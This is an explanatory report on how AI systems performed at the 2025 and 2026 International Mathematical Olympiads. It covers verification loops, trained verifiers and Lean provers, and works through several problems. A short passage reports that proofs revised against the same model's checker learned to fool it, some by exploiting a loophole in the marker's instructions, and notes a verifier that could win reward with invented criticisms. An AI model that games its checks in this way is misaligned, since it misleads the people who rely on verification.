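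One of the problems that Deep Think solved had a MOHS rating of 30, between medium and hard. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the author recalls writing in March that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed for that problem, and that small improvements could be enough to solve it. On this view, Deep Think made better use of an ability that earlier models already had.

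### The best of 32 drafts

For the IMO in July, MathArena gave publicly available models more help by running a knockout tournament between proofs (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). For each answer, a model wrote 32 drafts and compared them in pairs, with the winners advancing until one was left for the human graders. Each model produced four such answers per problem.

This kind of selection can greatly help a weak model if the judge is good. If each draft has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 32 independent drafts is correct is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. A perfect judge would therefore raise the success rate from 5% to about 81%, while a judge that picked at random would leave it at 5%.

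| Model | Total, of 42 | Cost of six answers | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
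| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 2.9 | $15 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among models released before the contest, with a little over 31%. GPT-5, released after the contest, scored 38%. Neither would have won a medal, since the bronze cutoff was 19 points out of 42, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

One grader looked quickly through some of the drafts that the models had rejected, found many of them very weak, and guessed that scores would have been below 10% without selection. If this is roughly right, selection at least tripled Gemini's score. It would also mean either that the models had become better judges of proofs than the USAMO experiment suggested, or that choosing the better of two proofs is easier than marking a single proof.

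### Huang and Yang's checking loop

Selecting among drafts yields a correct proof only if one of them already contains it, while a checking loop also tries to repair the drafts. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, 2025) describes a six-step loop built around existing models. The same model performs every step, with web search, code and all other tools switched off.

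1. **Draft.** The model writes a proof. Its instructions say that a correct answer with a flawed argument counts as a failure, and that if it can't finish, it should present only partial results that it can prove. Most first drafts were still poor.
2. **Self-improvement.** The model rereads its draft and tries to improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. This step gives it a second allowance.
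3. **Error report.** In a new role as an IMO marker, the model checks the proof line by line and lists the problems without fixing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but needs more support.
4. **Review of the report.** The model goes through the list and deletes complaints that aren't real errors. This step is optional.
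5. **Correction.** The model revises the proof using the report. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, as the author of a paper might do for a referee. The proof then goes back to step 3.
6. **Acceptance or rejection.** The program accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. It rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after many rounds.

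One example of a critical error in the marker's instructions is concluding from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, this would mean 2 > 3.) The marker skips every step that depends on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes the claim is true and checks the rest, so that one report can cover the whole proof.

The five checks guard against a marker that sometimes misses errors. If it missed a certain error 30% of the time and the checks were independent, the error would survive all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400.

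Huang and Yang report that the loop solved Problems 1 to 5 with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. It failed on Problem 6 with all three. As baselines they quote MathArena's best-of-32 scores, which they give as 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok 4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. Balunovic and colleagues' own table puts Grok 4 at only 5 points, or 12%, so on those figures the loop helped Grok 4 even more than Huang and Yang claimed. (They also give their own result as 85.7%, but five problems out of six is 83.3%.)

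In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a large grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. With Gemini, the loop returned the obvious answer, 4048, and a false proof that fewer tiles would not be enough. The proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows, but a wide tile can be to the right of the uncovered square in one row and to the left of it in another. OpenAI's experimental model had returned no answer to this problem.

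### Hints, repeated runs and public solutions

In the first version of their paper, Huang and Yang tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it hints to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They argued that such general advice only saved computing time. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else in the code, and obtained proofs of both problems using more computation. This largely answers the objection that the model was able to solve the problems only because of the hints. The hints did make it more efficient, however, and would also have helped a contestant, who has 4.5 hours for three problems.

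Repeated runs are harder to assess. Huang and Yang write that they ran the procedure "some number of times" for each problem, in parallel or one after another. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts this at up to 100 runs of about 20 rounds each, which can mean thousands of requests to the model for one problem. MathArena's tournament among 32 drafts needed far fewer requests, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of checking from that of extra computing.

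The tests also took place after the solutions were public. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the contest and couldn't search the web, so they had no obvious access to the solutions. GPT-5 might have trained on them. As Huang and Yang point out, this would have raised its baseline as well, but a partly memorized solution may help more when the model gets hundreds of chances to complete it.

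Huang and Yang could also read the solutions, and they judged the final proofs correct themselves. They published every proof in full, but Epoch AI pointed out that nobody had independently verified the claim or registered the experiment in advance. They observed that their marker seldom missed a critical error, but they had no figures for this.

MathArena ran a fairer test of the published code, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contest held after its release, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. This is good evidence that the loop works on unseen problems, at least when the model can already earn more than half the marks by itself.

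### Proofs that fool the checker

The loop did much worse on harder problems. Dang and colleagues report that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of more than $300 per problem, it scored 24% on the 30 hard proof problems in IMO-Bench. Google's gold-scoring model had earned 65.7% on the same problems. The loop produced a proof that passed all five checks for 28 of the 30 problems, but most of those proofs were completely wrong.

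The five checks aren't independent, since the same model makes all of them and may miss the same error each time. Independent checks could hardly all have failed so often. The loop makes this worse by revising a proof until it passes the checker, which can happen because the proof has become correct or because its errors have become harder for that checker to detect. Dang and colleagues call the second outcome a "cognitive well". They also found proofs that exploited a logical loophole in the instructions for Huang and Yang's marker.

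Their own procedure is meant to escape the well by taking doubtful claims out of the proof. The model writes four proofs, and a strict grader lists their gaps. If none of the proofs gets full marks in three separate checks, the model states the missing steps as separate conjectures. Fresh copies of the model, which haven't seen the proof, then try to prove or disprove each conjecture. The program saves whatever they prove and gives it to every attempt in the next round except one, which starts from nothing to keep some variety.

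The false proof of Problem 6 shows why this could help. The claim that every tile lies on one side of the uncovered squares is easy to accept inside a long argument. If a model is asked separately to disprove that claim, it only needs to find one wide tile as a counterexample.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, this procedure scored 87.6% on the 30 problems at an average cost of about $9 each. Part of the saving came from using a newer and better model, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Huang and Yang had used, the procedure still more than doubled their loop's score for less than a tenth of the cost. An automatic grader produced most of the scores. Human experts marked one full run with each of two earlier Gemini models, and their marks largely agreed with the grader's.

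### Training models to check

In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeekMath-V2, which used models trained for separate tasks instead of relying on instructions. One wrote proofs, another verified them, and a "meta-verifier" judged whether the verifier's criticisms were sound. Without the meta-verifier, the verifier could learn to reject bad proofs for invented reasons and still be rewarded. The trained verifier also let DeepSeek reward whole proofs in reinforcement learning, a problem OpenAI had said it had solved, without explaining how.

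DeepSeekMath-V2 reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO problems and 61.9% on the 30 hard problems in IMO-Bench, close to Google's model. Dang and colleagues report that at full strength it could make up to 64,000 requests per problem, at an estimated cost of $3,000, and that it marked each answer 64 times.

NVIDIA developed this approach further and published its models, training data, code and submitted proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, started with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general language model, and made two specialised versions. They trained the first on 414,890 examples generated with the help of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly 70% were examples of checking a proof or reviewing such a check, and only 14% were first attempts at a proof. They trained the second by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in one, two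 or three of four attempts, because it would have learned little from problems it always or never solved.

At the 2026 IMO, the original model and the two specialists worked together, without Lean or other tools.

- In the first round, they wrote 384 proofs of each problem, using eight sets of instructions that suggested different strategies, such as looking for a counterexample first.
- The two specialists judged every proof 16 times in total. The program accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments called it complete and correct.
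- If no proof passed, the models revised the 16 best, with the criticisms attached, to produce 192 new ones. This could continue for up to eight rounds.
- All three models then scored the remaining candidates from 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the program submitted the proof with the highest average.

Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one more than the gold cutoff. It solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 completely and earned one point on each of the other two. This result is much stronger evidence than Huang and Yang's, because NVIDIA had to submit its proofs during the contest and didn't mark them itself. The run took about 4,800 hours of computing on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and generated 2.3 billion tokens.

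The system failed to solve Problems 3 and 6. Even with so much training in verification, it scored its own proofs of both problems too high, so its verifiers estimated its total at about 32 points. A separate jury of models, which Moshkov and colleagues used afterwards, also scored the two proofs too high.

### How much came from the model?

A single draft by Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored perhaps 4 points on the 2025 IMO, if the MathArena grader's guess is right. Choosing the best of 32 drafts raised that to about 13, and Huang and Yang's loop would have earned 35 if markers had accepted all five proofs. On these rough figures, about 30 of the 35 points came from extra computing and checking, with no change to the model. Epoch AI reached a similar view from MathArena's results alone, writing that "plain old test-time scaling gets much of the way to gold".

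The estimate relies on a guess at one end and on Huang and Yang's own marking at the other. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI and Google reached the same score, since both trained their models further. It does show that the public models were closer to gold in July 2025 than the scores of 13 and 35 suggest. They could already find most of the ideas needed for the five problems, but couldn't reliably turn those ideas into complete proofs in one attempt.

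Better models still made a large difference. With the same best-of-32 procedure, OpenAI's score rose from 7 points with o3, released in April 2025, to 16 with GPT-5, released in August. A good procedure can also widen the gap between models. On the 30 hard problems, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15.2% with a single request. Dang and colleagues' procedure raised these scores to 85.7% and 66.7%, widening the gap from 9 to 19 percentage points. This makes sense if checking multiplies a model's chance of finding the right idea, because a model with almost no chance would then gain little.

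NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IMO reached that limit. The system finished its four complete proofs within 76 minutes and its two one-point attempts within 100, and the rest of the 4.5 hours added nothing to its score. When Moshkov and colleagues let it continue after the deadline, it found a better attempt at Problem 6 after nearly eight and a half hours but never improved its proof of Problem 3. Independent mathematicians thought the new attempt at Problem 6 was worth 4 points.

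## Formal provers at the 2025 contest

Two provers that write in Lean attempted the 2025 IMO: Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, and Seed-Prover, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Each eventually solved Problems 1 to 5, the same five as the prose models from OpenAI and Google. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, which prevents the kind of mistake NVIDIA's verifiers made at the 2026 IMO, when they gave two of the system's own proofs more marks than they deserved. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed-Prover wrote Lean proofs of statements that people had translated, so comparing them with AlphaProof is fairer than comparing the prose models with it.

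### Aristotle: a prose plan, proved in pieces

AlphaProof looked for a proof of the whole problem, one tactic at a time. Harmonic's paper, *Aristotle* (2025), describes a system that first makes a plan in ordinary language.

1. A language model writes a proof in prose.
2. It reorganises the proof into a series of lemmas (intermediate results), each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statement of each lemma into Lean and corrects any errors that Lean reports.
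4. A search program looks for Lean proofs of the lemmas and then of the problem itself.
5. If the problem remains unproved, the model sees which lemmas the search proved. It keeps those and writes new ones, and the cycle repeats.

A prose proof that contains an error can still help Aristotle produce a formal one. For Problem 4, which concerns infinite sequences built from divisors, one draft failed to distinguish a sequence that decreases at some point from one that decreases at every step, an error a hurried reader could easily miss. Aristotle had to repair the argument to get it through Lean, but the final proof kept the draft's main idea.

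Aristotle's search resembles AlphaProof's, but its model has over 200 billion parameters, to AlphaProof's 3 billion, and can reason in prose before choosing a tactic. For each goal, the search can also try to prove the negation, which exposes false lemmas. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle trains further while working on a hard problem, but it trains on its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas, whereas AlphaProof trains on variants of the problem.

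Some of Aristotle's proofs introduce concepts that don't appear in the problem. Problem 3 is about functions *f* on the positive integers for which *f*(*a*) always divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*). Aristotle defined the set of primes *p* with *f*(*p*) > 1 and used it in several lemmas. This is closer to how a person works than AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 of 2024, which split into many cases. But the set is a fairly natural idea, since the usual human solution also depends on the values of *f* at primes.

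A separate geometry program, Yuclid, follows AlphaGeometry's design and runs up to 500 times as fast. It also keeps a table of squared lengths, which lets it use Pythagoras' theorem, whose absence from AlphaGeometry had surprised Sicca and colleagues. Given ready-made diagrams, Yuclid's deduction engine alone solves 17 of AlphaGeometry's 30 test problems and runs out of deductions on the rest in about 0.4 seconds.

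Harmonic's staff translated the six contest problems into Lean or the geometry language. All five non-geometry problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, as Myers (2025) noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements*. A language model with basic programming tools proposed the answers, which became part of the Lean statements. Harmonic ran many copies of the lemma cycle at once, but the paper doesn't report how long the runs took. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked about this in a discussion with Harmonic's chief executive and got no reply there.

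### Seed-Prover: thousands of small facts

Seed-Prover writes a complete Lean proof, then revises it using Lean's error messages. *Seed-Prover* (2025) explains that the model must first state and prove useful lemmas separately, then use them in the main proof. In ByteDance's toy example, a proof that 1 + 2 = 3 starts with two lemmas, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. If the main proof fails, the system keeps the lemmas that passed and can combine lemmas from different attempts.

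ByteDance used three levels of effort.

- **Light:** The model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. This was enough for Problem 2 of 2022. Without revision, the same model needed a budget of 8,192 attempts.
- **Medium:** When a difficult lemma holds up the main proof, the system runs the light procedure on that lemma alone. The resulting proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.
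- **Heavy:** The model proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it has thousands of proved facts, and it uses a few hundred of the most promising in a medium-level attempt.

The heavy setting addresses a weakness of AlphaProof's approach. For a problem about an unknown function, Seed-Prover might conjecture that the function never repeats a value, or that it takes every possible value, before knowing whether either fact will help. The human solution to Problem 6 of 2024 began with these two facts. When choosing which facts to keep, the system favours those it rarely managed to prove, because they are often crucial.

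Geometry again has its own program, Seed-Geometry, which was trained on 230 million machine-made problems. It solved 43 of the 50 problems on AlphaGeometry 2's test, one more than AlphaGeometry 2 did. It proved Problem 2 of the 2025 contest within two seconds of receiving the translated version.

### Thirty points by the deadline

The IMO invited ByteDance to take part and set an 18 July deadline for proofs. ByteDance Seed (2025) reported a score of 30, which it had confirmed with the IMO committee. That was a silver-medal score, five points below the gold cutoff.

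| Problem | Chen's rating | Points by the deadline | Time to a full proof | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Three days, then four more | 4,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | Two seconds | Separate geometry proof |
| 3 | 25 | 7 | Three days | 2,000 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | Three days | 4,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | Within one day | Not given |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | Not solved | None |

The abstract of *Seed-Prover* says that the company took part and fully proved five problems, but does not mention that the fifth proof was late. The results section separates the late proof from the other four.

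Problem 1, the easiest for people, took Seed-Prover the longest. It concerns lines that cover a triangular array of points, and a person can see almost at once that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. That kind of observation is awkward to express in Lean. Aristotle's proof avoided it too, using an algebraic argument about permutations, and was 96,000 characters long in Lean, compared with 6,400 for AlphaProof's solution to Problem 1 of 2024. ByteDance warns that Chen's ratings may be a poor guide to how hard a problem is to prove in Lean.

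### Compared with AlphaProof

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Seed-Prover (2025) | Aristotle (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 | 4 by the deadline, 5 in the end | 5 |
| Points | 28 | 30 by the deadline | Equivalent to 35 |
| Chen's rating of the hardest | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Longest time on a solved problem | Three days | Three days by the deadline, seven in the end | Not given |
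| Translation of the problems | By people | By people | By people |
| Source of the answers | Gemini | ByteDance's Seed1.6-Thinking | A language model with programming tools |

Seed-Prover solved as many problems within about three days as Google DeepMind's systems had solved a year earlier, and scored only two points more. Aristotle solved one more problem than Seed-Prover, but Harmonic announced the result on 28 July, nearly two weeks after students sat the contest papers, so Aristotle may have used much more time.

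The extra problem also didn't show that formal provers could now solve harder ones. Epoch AI noted that Harmonic couldn't claim to have solved any uncontaminated IMO problem (one whose solution the system can't have seen in training) harder than the hardest AlphaProof had solved. The same is true of Seed-Prover, which solved the same five problems as Harmonic. Neither system had much chance to do better, because the 2025 exam had no problems with a difficulty rating between 25 and 50.

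Results on older problems suggest some progress. ByteDance tested Seed-Prover on 155 past IMO problems, and it proved 85% of those in algebra, 76% in number theory and 50% in combinatorics. AlphaProof's success rates with its largest budget were 73%, 76% and 20%. The two sets of problems differ, however, and only 14 of ByteDance's were in combinatorics. Most of ByteDance's problems came from collections that people had already put into Lean, which may favour problems that are easy to formalize. On a separate benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, Seed-Prover proved only 30. It did prove Problem 2 of 2017, which Chen rates 40, but solutions to that problem had been public for eight years.

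In 2025, humans still had to translate the problems into formal language, although Aristotle translated its own lemmas. A mistranslated lemma does little harm, because the final proof either works without it or fails.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the small program at Lean's core is sound. Lean can't check whether the statement means the same as the problem on the exam paper, so somebody who understands both has to compare them.

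Even careful experts make mistakes in formal statements. Harmonic gave Aristotle exercises from several chapters of Terence Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis, and it found four that were false as written. Machine translation is much less reliable. *Euclean* (2026) describes a test in which Aristotle attempted 100 geometry problems that a program had translated into Lean. It proved 25 and left 19 undecided, and the other 56 had Lean statements that were false or trivial mistranslations.

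Translators also make choices that may affect how hard a problem is. Problem 1 can be stated with lines in the plane or with whole numbers alone, and one Lean user wondered whether the second version would be easier to prove. Myers published neutral Lean versions of all six problems and wrote that systems that didn't share a common version would deserve criticism for "evading comparability". Harmonic and ByteDance each used its own version. Harmonic's chief executive replied that there had been no official AI competition, and so no official Lean statements.

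The proof itself can also rely on more than Lean's core. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* claimed that the proofs "critically did not require human checking". Other Lean users soon noticed that some of the proofs used `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result. Anyone who trusts such a proof must trust Lean's whole compiler as well as its core, and there are known ways to exploit this.

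The calculations were tiny. Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, counted one in the proof of Problem 3, a check that 2 divides 8 exactly three times, and four in the first proof of Problem 4. Kim Morrison, another Lean user, reviewed them by hand and thought they were correct. The mathematics is not in serious doubt, but Myers argued that a proof needing this kind of review counts as an informal solution. He said the same of geometry proofs that rely on facts read from a diagram, including AlphaGeometry 2's in 2024.

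Even with these exceptions, a reader has far less to check in a Lean proof than in a prose proof. Only the statement and a handful of calculations need checking, and they take up a few lines, while the full proof can run to thousands.

### Why the prose models got the attention

The formal provers drew less attention partly because their results came later. Two much better-known companies had already claimed gold when ByteDance announced its silver-medal score on 23 July, and Harmonic announced its result five days after that.

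The prose results were also more surprising than the formal ones. The Lean user Jason Rute recalled, in a discussion opened by Asher (2025), *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, that a year earlier an AI system could do well at the IMO only by using Lean. AlphaProof had already shown that search and automatic checking could produce olympiad proofs, so people expected a better Lean prover next. Few expected a language model to do as well without any automatic check on its reasoning. Rute thought the main appeal of OpenAI's training was that it apparently worked where answers are hard to verify, which could make it useful well beyond mathematics.

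The prose models also needed neither translators nor days of computing. In both respects Seed-Prover was still where AlphaProof had been.

Harmonic answered that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as writing one. This matters little for six olympiad problems, which plenty of former medallists can mark, but much more if a system produces hundreds of proofs, or proofs that only a few specialists can follow.

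Seed-Prover and Aristotle both rely on language models that reason in prose, break a problem into lemmas and learn from Lean's feedback, though Seed-Prover writes whole proofs and Aristotle builds them step by step. Both systems also benefited from the improvements in language models that made the results with prose proofs possible.

### Formal provers since the contest

In December 2025, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that a new version had proved the same five IMO problems within 16.5 hours, down from about a week for the original. That is still longer than the nine hours contestants get. Lean proofs of all five had also been public for months by then.

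A newer contest, the 2025 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, provided better evidence. That same month, Zheng (2025) announced a result on it in *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*. The start-up Axiom Math also published Lean proofs of the Putnam problems, with instructions for checking them in a separate verification program. Axiom's prover spent over eight hours on the last problem. By September 2026 it was first on Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

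Aristotle has since been used in research. *Positivity and negativity for $h$-bases for $n$* (2026), a number theory paper, credits it with finding and verifying the first proofs of some of the paper's results. One author then studied those proofs and wrote new ones for publication, using some of Aristotle's methods.

Much of modern mathematics remains out of reach for these provers because nobody has yet defined the necessary objects in Lean. Responding to the Putnam result, Kevin Buzzard wrote that he had only just become able to state the main theorem of his PhD thesis, then 30 years old, using mathlib. Mathlib was still a long way from covering the intermediate results the proof needs.

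## How hard the 2025 problems were

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance built their systems in different ways, yet all four eventually solved the same five problems and failed on the same one. The exam itself explains much of this pattern. Greg Burnham's article for Epoch AI gives Chen's rating of each problem and assesses the proofs from OpenAI's and Google's models. The last column summarises that assessment.

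| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | What it asks | The prose models' proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | How many of the lines covering a triangle of points can be "sunny" | Correct, with long algebra in place of a visual step |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Prove that a certain line touches a circle | Correct but laborious |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | How fast a function with a divisibility property can grow | Correct, by the usual human route |
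| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Which numbers can start a sequence built from divisors | Correct, by the usual human route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Who wins a game of choosing numbers | Correct, by the usual human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | The fewest tiles that cover a grid in a certain way | Not solved |

The 2025 paper had one hard problem instead of the usual two. Chen rated the other five problems 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, in 2001. He rated the hard problem 50, a level he labels "brutal" and had given to only two earlier IMO problems, Problem 6 of 2007 and Problem 6 of 2020.

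The 2025 paper therefore had no problems rated from 30 to 45. The contests from 2000 to 2024 included 59 problems in that range, more than two a year on average, and only the 2001 paper had none. The prose models and the formal provers had no chance to attempt a problem of similar difficulty to the hardest one AlphaProof had solved, which was rated 40.

### Problem 1: a step that people can see

Problem 1 starts with a triangular array of points, with *n* points along each side, and *n* lines that together pass through all of them. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. Contestants had to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every *n* of at least 3.

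*IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) counts the 3(*n* − 1) points on the triangle's outer edge. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the *n* lines would cover at most 2*n* edge points, which is enough to cover them all only when *n* is 3 or less. In any larger triangle, at least one line must therefore run along a side.

Removing that line and the points on it leaves a smaller triangle and one fewer line. The removed line wasn't sunny, so the number of sunny lines hasn't changed. Repeating this reduces the problem to *n* = 3, where there are only six points and a few cases to check.

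Chen needs one sentence for the removal step, because anyone can see from the picture that a smaller triangle is left. OpenAI's and Google's models proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thinks language models lack the spatial intuition to see it, and guesses that the two models just needed more thinking time to work around this. None of the public models that MathArena had tested by early August solved this problem, which was the easiest on the exam for people.

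### Problem 3: trying the obvious values

Problem 3 had the highest rating of the five that the models solved. It concerns functions *f* that turn each positive integer into a positive integer, such that for all *a* and *b*

*f*(*a*) divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*).

The problem is to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every such function and every *n*. Chen's solution, with some steps filled in, goes as follows.

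1. Put *a* = *b* = *n*. Then *f*(*n*) divides *n*ⁿ − *f*(*n*)^*f*(*n*). It also divides the second term, which is a power of *f*(*n*), so it divides *n*ⁿ. In particular, if *p* is prime, *f*(*p*) divides *p*ᵖ and must be 1 or a power of *p*.
2. Suppose that *f*(*q*) is greater than 1 for some prime *q*. Then *q* divides *f*(*q*), so putting *a* = *q* and *b* = *n* shows that *q* divides *n*^*q* − *f*(*n*)^*f*(*q*). Fermat's little theorem states that a number and its *q*th power leave the same remainder on division by *q*. Since *f*(*q*) is a power of *q*, both exponents can be dropped, and *q* divides *n* − *f*(*n*) for every *n*.
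3. If there were infinitely many such primes, *n* − *f*(*n*) would have infinitely many prime divisors, so it would have to be 0. This is the function *f*(*n*) = *n*, which satisfies the condition and needs only *c* = 1. For every other function, *f*(*q*) = 1 for all large enough primes *q*.
4. Let *p* be any odd prime. Choose a large prime *q* that doesn't leave remainder 1 on division by *p*, and put *a* = *p* and *b* = *q*. Then *f*(*p*) divides *q*ᵖ − 1, which leaves the same remainder as *q* − 1 on division by *p* and so isn't a multiple of *p*. But *f*(*p*) is 1 or a power of *p*, so it must be 1.
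5. Suppose that an odd prime *p* divides *f*(*n*). Put *a* = *n* and *b* = *p*. Since *f*(*p*) = 1, *f*(*n*) divides *p*ⁿ − 1, and so *p* does too. That is impossible, because *p*ⁿ − 1 is one less than a multiple of *p*. So every value of *f* is a power of 2 (possibly 1).
6. Put *a* = *n* and *b* = 5. Then *f*(*n*) divides 5ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5ⁿ − 1 is at most 4 times the largest power of 2 that divides *n*. So *f*(*n*) ≤ 4*n*.

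For example, when *n* = 6, the largest power of 2 dividing *n* is 2, and 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 = 8 × 1,953, so *f*(6) can be at most 8.

It remains to show that no constant below 4 works. Let *f*(*n*) be 1 when *n* is odd, 16 when *n* = 4, and 2 for every other even number. Only the case *a* = 4 needs checking, where 16 must divide *b*⁴ − *f*(*b*)¹⁶. If *b* is odd, *b*⁴ is one more than a multiple of 16 and *f*(*b*)¹⁶ is 1. If *b* is even, both terms are multiples of 16. So the function meets the condition, *f*(4) = 4 × 4, and the answer is *c* = 4.

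The proof uses some theory, but it doesn't need a new object or an unexpected point of view. Almost every step substitutes a natural value, first *a* = *b*, then primes, then a small prime. Burnham describes the style as "just do what's obvious" and notes that both models followed this path with minor variations. OpenAI's version of step 5 is tersely worded but uses the same contradiction.

### Problem 6: the better arrangement

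In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that could be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column had exactly one uncovered square. The tiles could not overlap.

The natural arrangement puts the gaps on the diagonal. Each row then needs one tile to the left of its gap and one to the right, except the first and last rows, which need only one each. That makes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048 tiles. On a 4 × 4 grid, the same arrangement takes six tiles, but moving the gaps brings the number down to five. (Dots are gaps, and each letter is one tile.)

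```text
Gaps on the diagonal      Gaps moved

     . A A A               A . B B
     B . C C               A C C .
     D D . E               . C C D
     F F F .               E E . D
```

The arrangement on the right saves a tile because the square C fits between the four gaps. *Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the next version of the pattern, on a 9 × 9 grid. It has four 3 × 3 squares in the middle and eight smaller tiles around the edge, 12 in all, where the diagonal would need 16. In general, a *k*² × *k*² grid needs (*k* − 1)² square tiles and 4(*k* − 1) edge tiles. Since 2025 = 45², the answer to Problem 6 is 44² + 4 × 44 = 2112, just over half the natural guess.

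Working through small grids, the usual way to find a pattern, is misleading here. Wu and colleagues report that the smallest numbers of tiles for grids of side 2 to 8 are 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. These fit the formula (3*n* − 1)/2, rounded down, which would give 3037 for the full grid. The formula first fails at 9 × 9, where it gives 13 but the correct number is 12. An exhaustive computer search is already infeasible at 16 × 16.

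### Why 2111 tiles are never enough

A contestant who found the pattern would still have to prove that no other arrangement of gaps does better. In *ComBench*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe all the known approaches as hard and say that a proof using the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, a result about ordered lists of numbers, seems to be the shortest.

The theorem applies to the list of the gap's column in each row, from top to bottom, which is 2, 4, 1, 3 for the five-tile arrangement. Let *a* be the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked from the list in order, with skips allowed, and let *b* be the length of the longest decreasing one. Here both are 2, since 2, 4 is a longest increasing sequence and 4, 1 is a longest decreasing one. By the theorem, *a* × *b* is at least *n*, the length of the list.

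The proof then marks *n* + *a* + *b* − 3 covered squares, chosen so that the smallest rectangle containing any two of them also contains a gap. No tile can cover two marked squares, because it would also cover a gap, so each marked square needs its own tile. If *a* × *b* is at least 2025, then *a* + *b* is at least 90, and at least 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112 tiles are needed. For gaps on the diagonal, *a* is 2025 and *b* is 1, which gives 4048 again.

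The question gives no hint of increasing sequences or of which squares to mark. In Problem 3, each substitution helps the solver choose the next, but here a solver can try many things and learn almost nothing. Burnham says hard IMO problems require abstraction (deriving general truths), creativity (inventing something new) and depth (many steps), and that this one requires a lot of all three. Only six contestants solved it.

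### How models failed on it

In Huang and Yang's checking loop, the answer 4048 had rested on a false claim about where tiles can lie. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) includes an attempt with a different mistake. The model's argument considers only gaps on the diagonal, on the grounds that reordering the columns doesn't change the number of tiles. The 4 × 4 grids show why this is wrong. Reordering the columns can turn the right-hand arrangement into the left-hand one, but it cuts tile C in two.

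MathArena's marking scheme offered one point for an arrangement with the right number of tiles. No AI system received any credit, so Burnham infers that none found the answer, let alone the proof.

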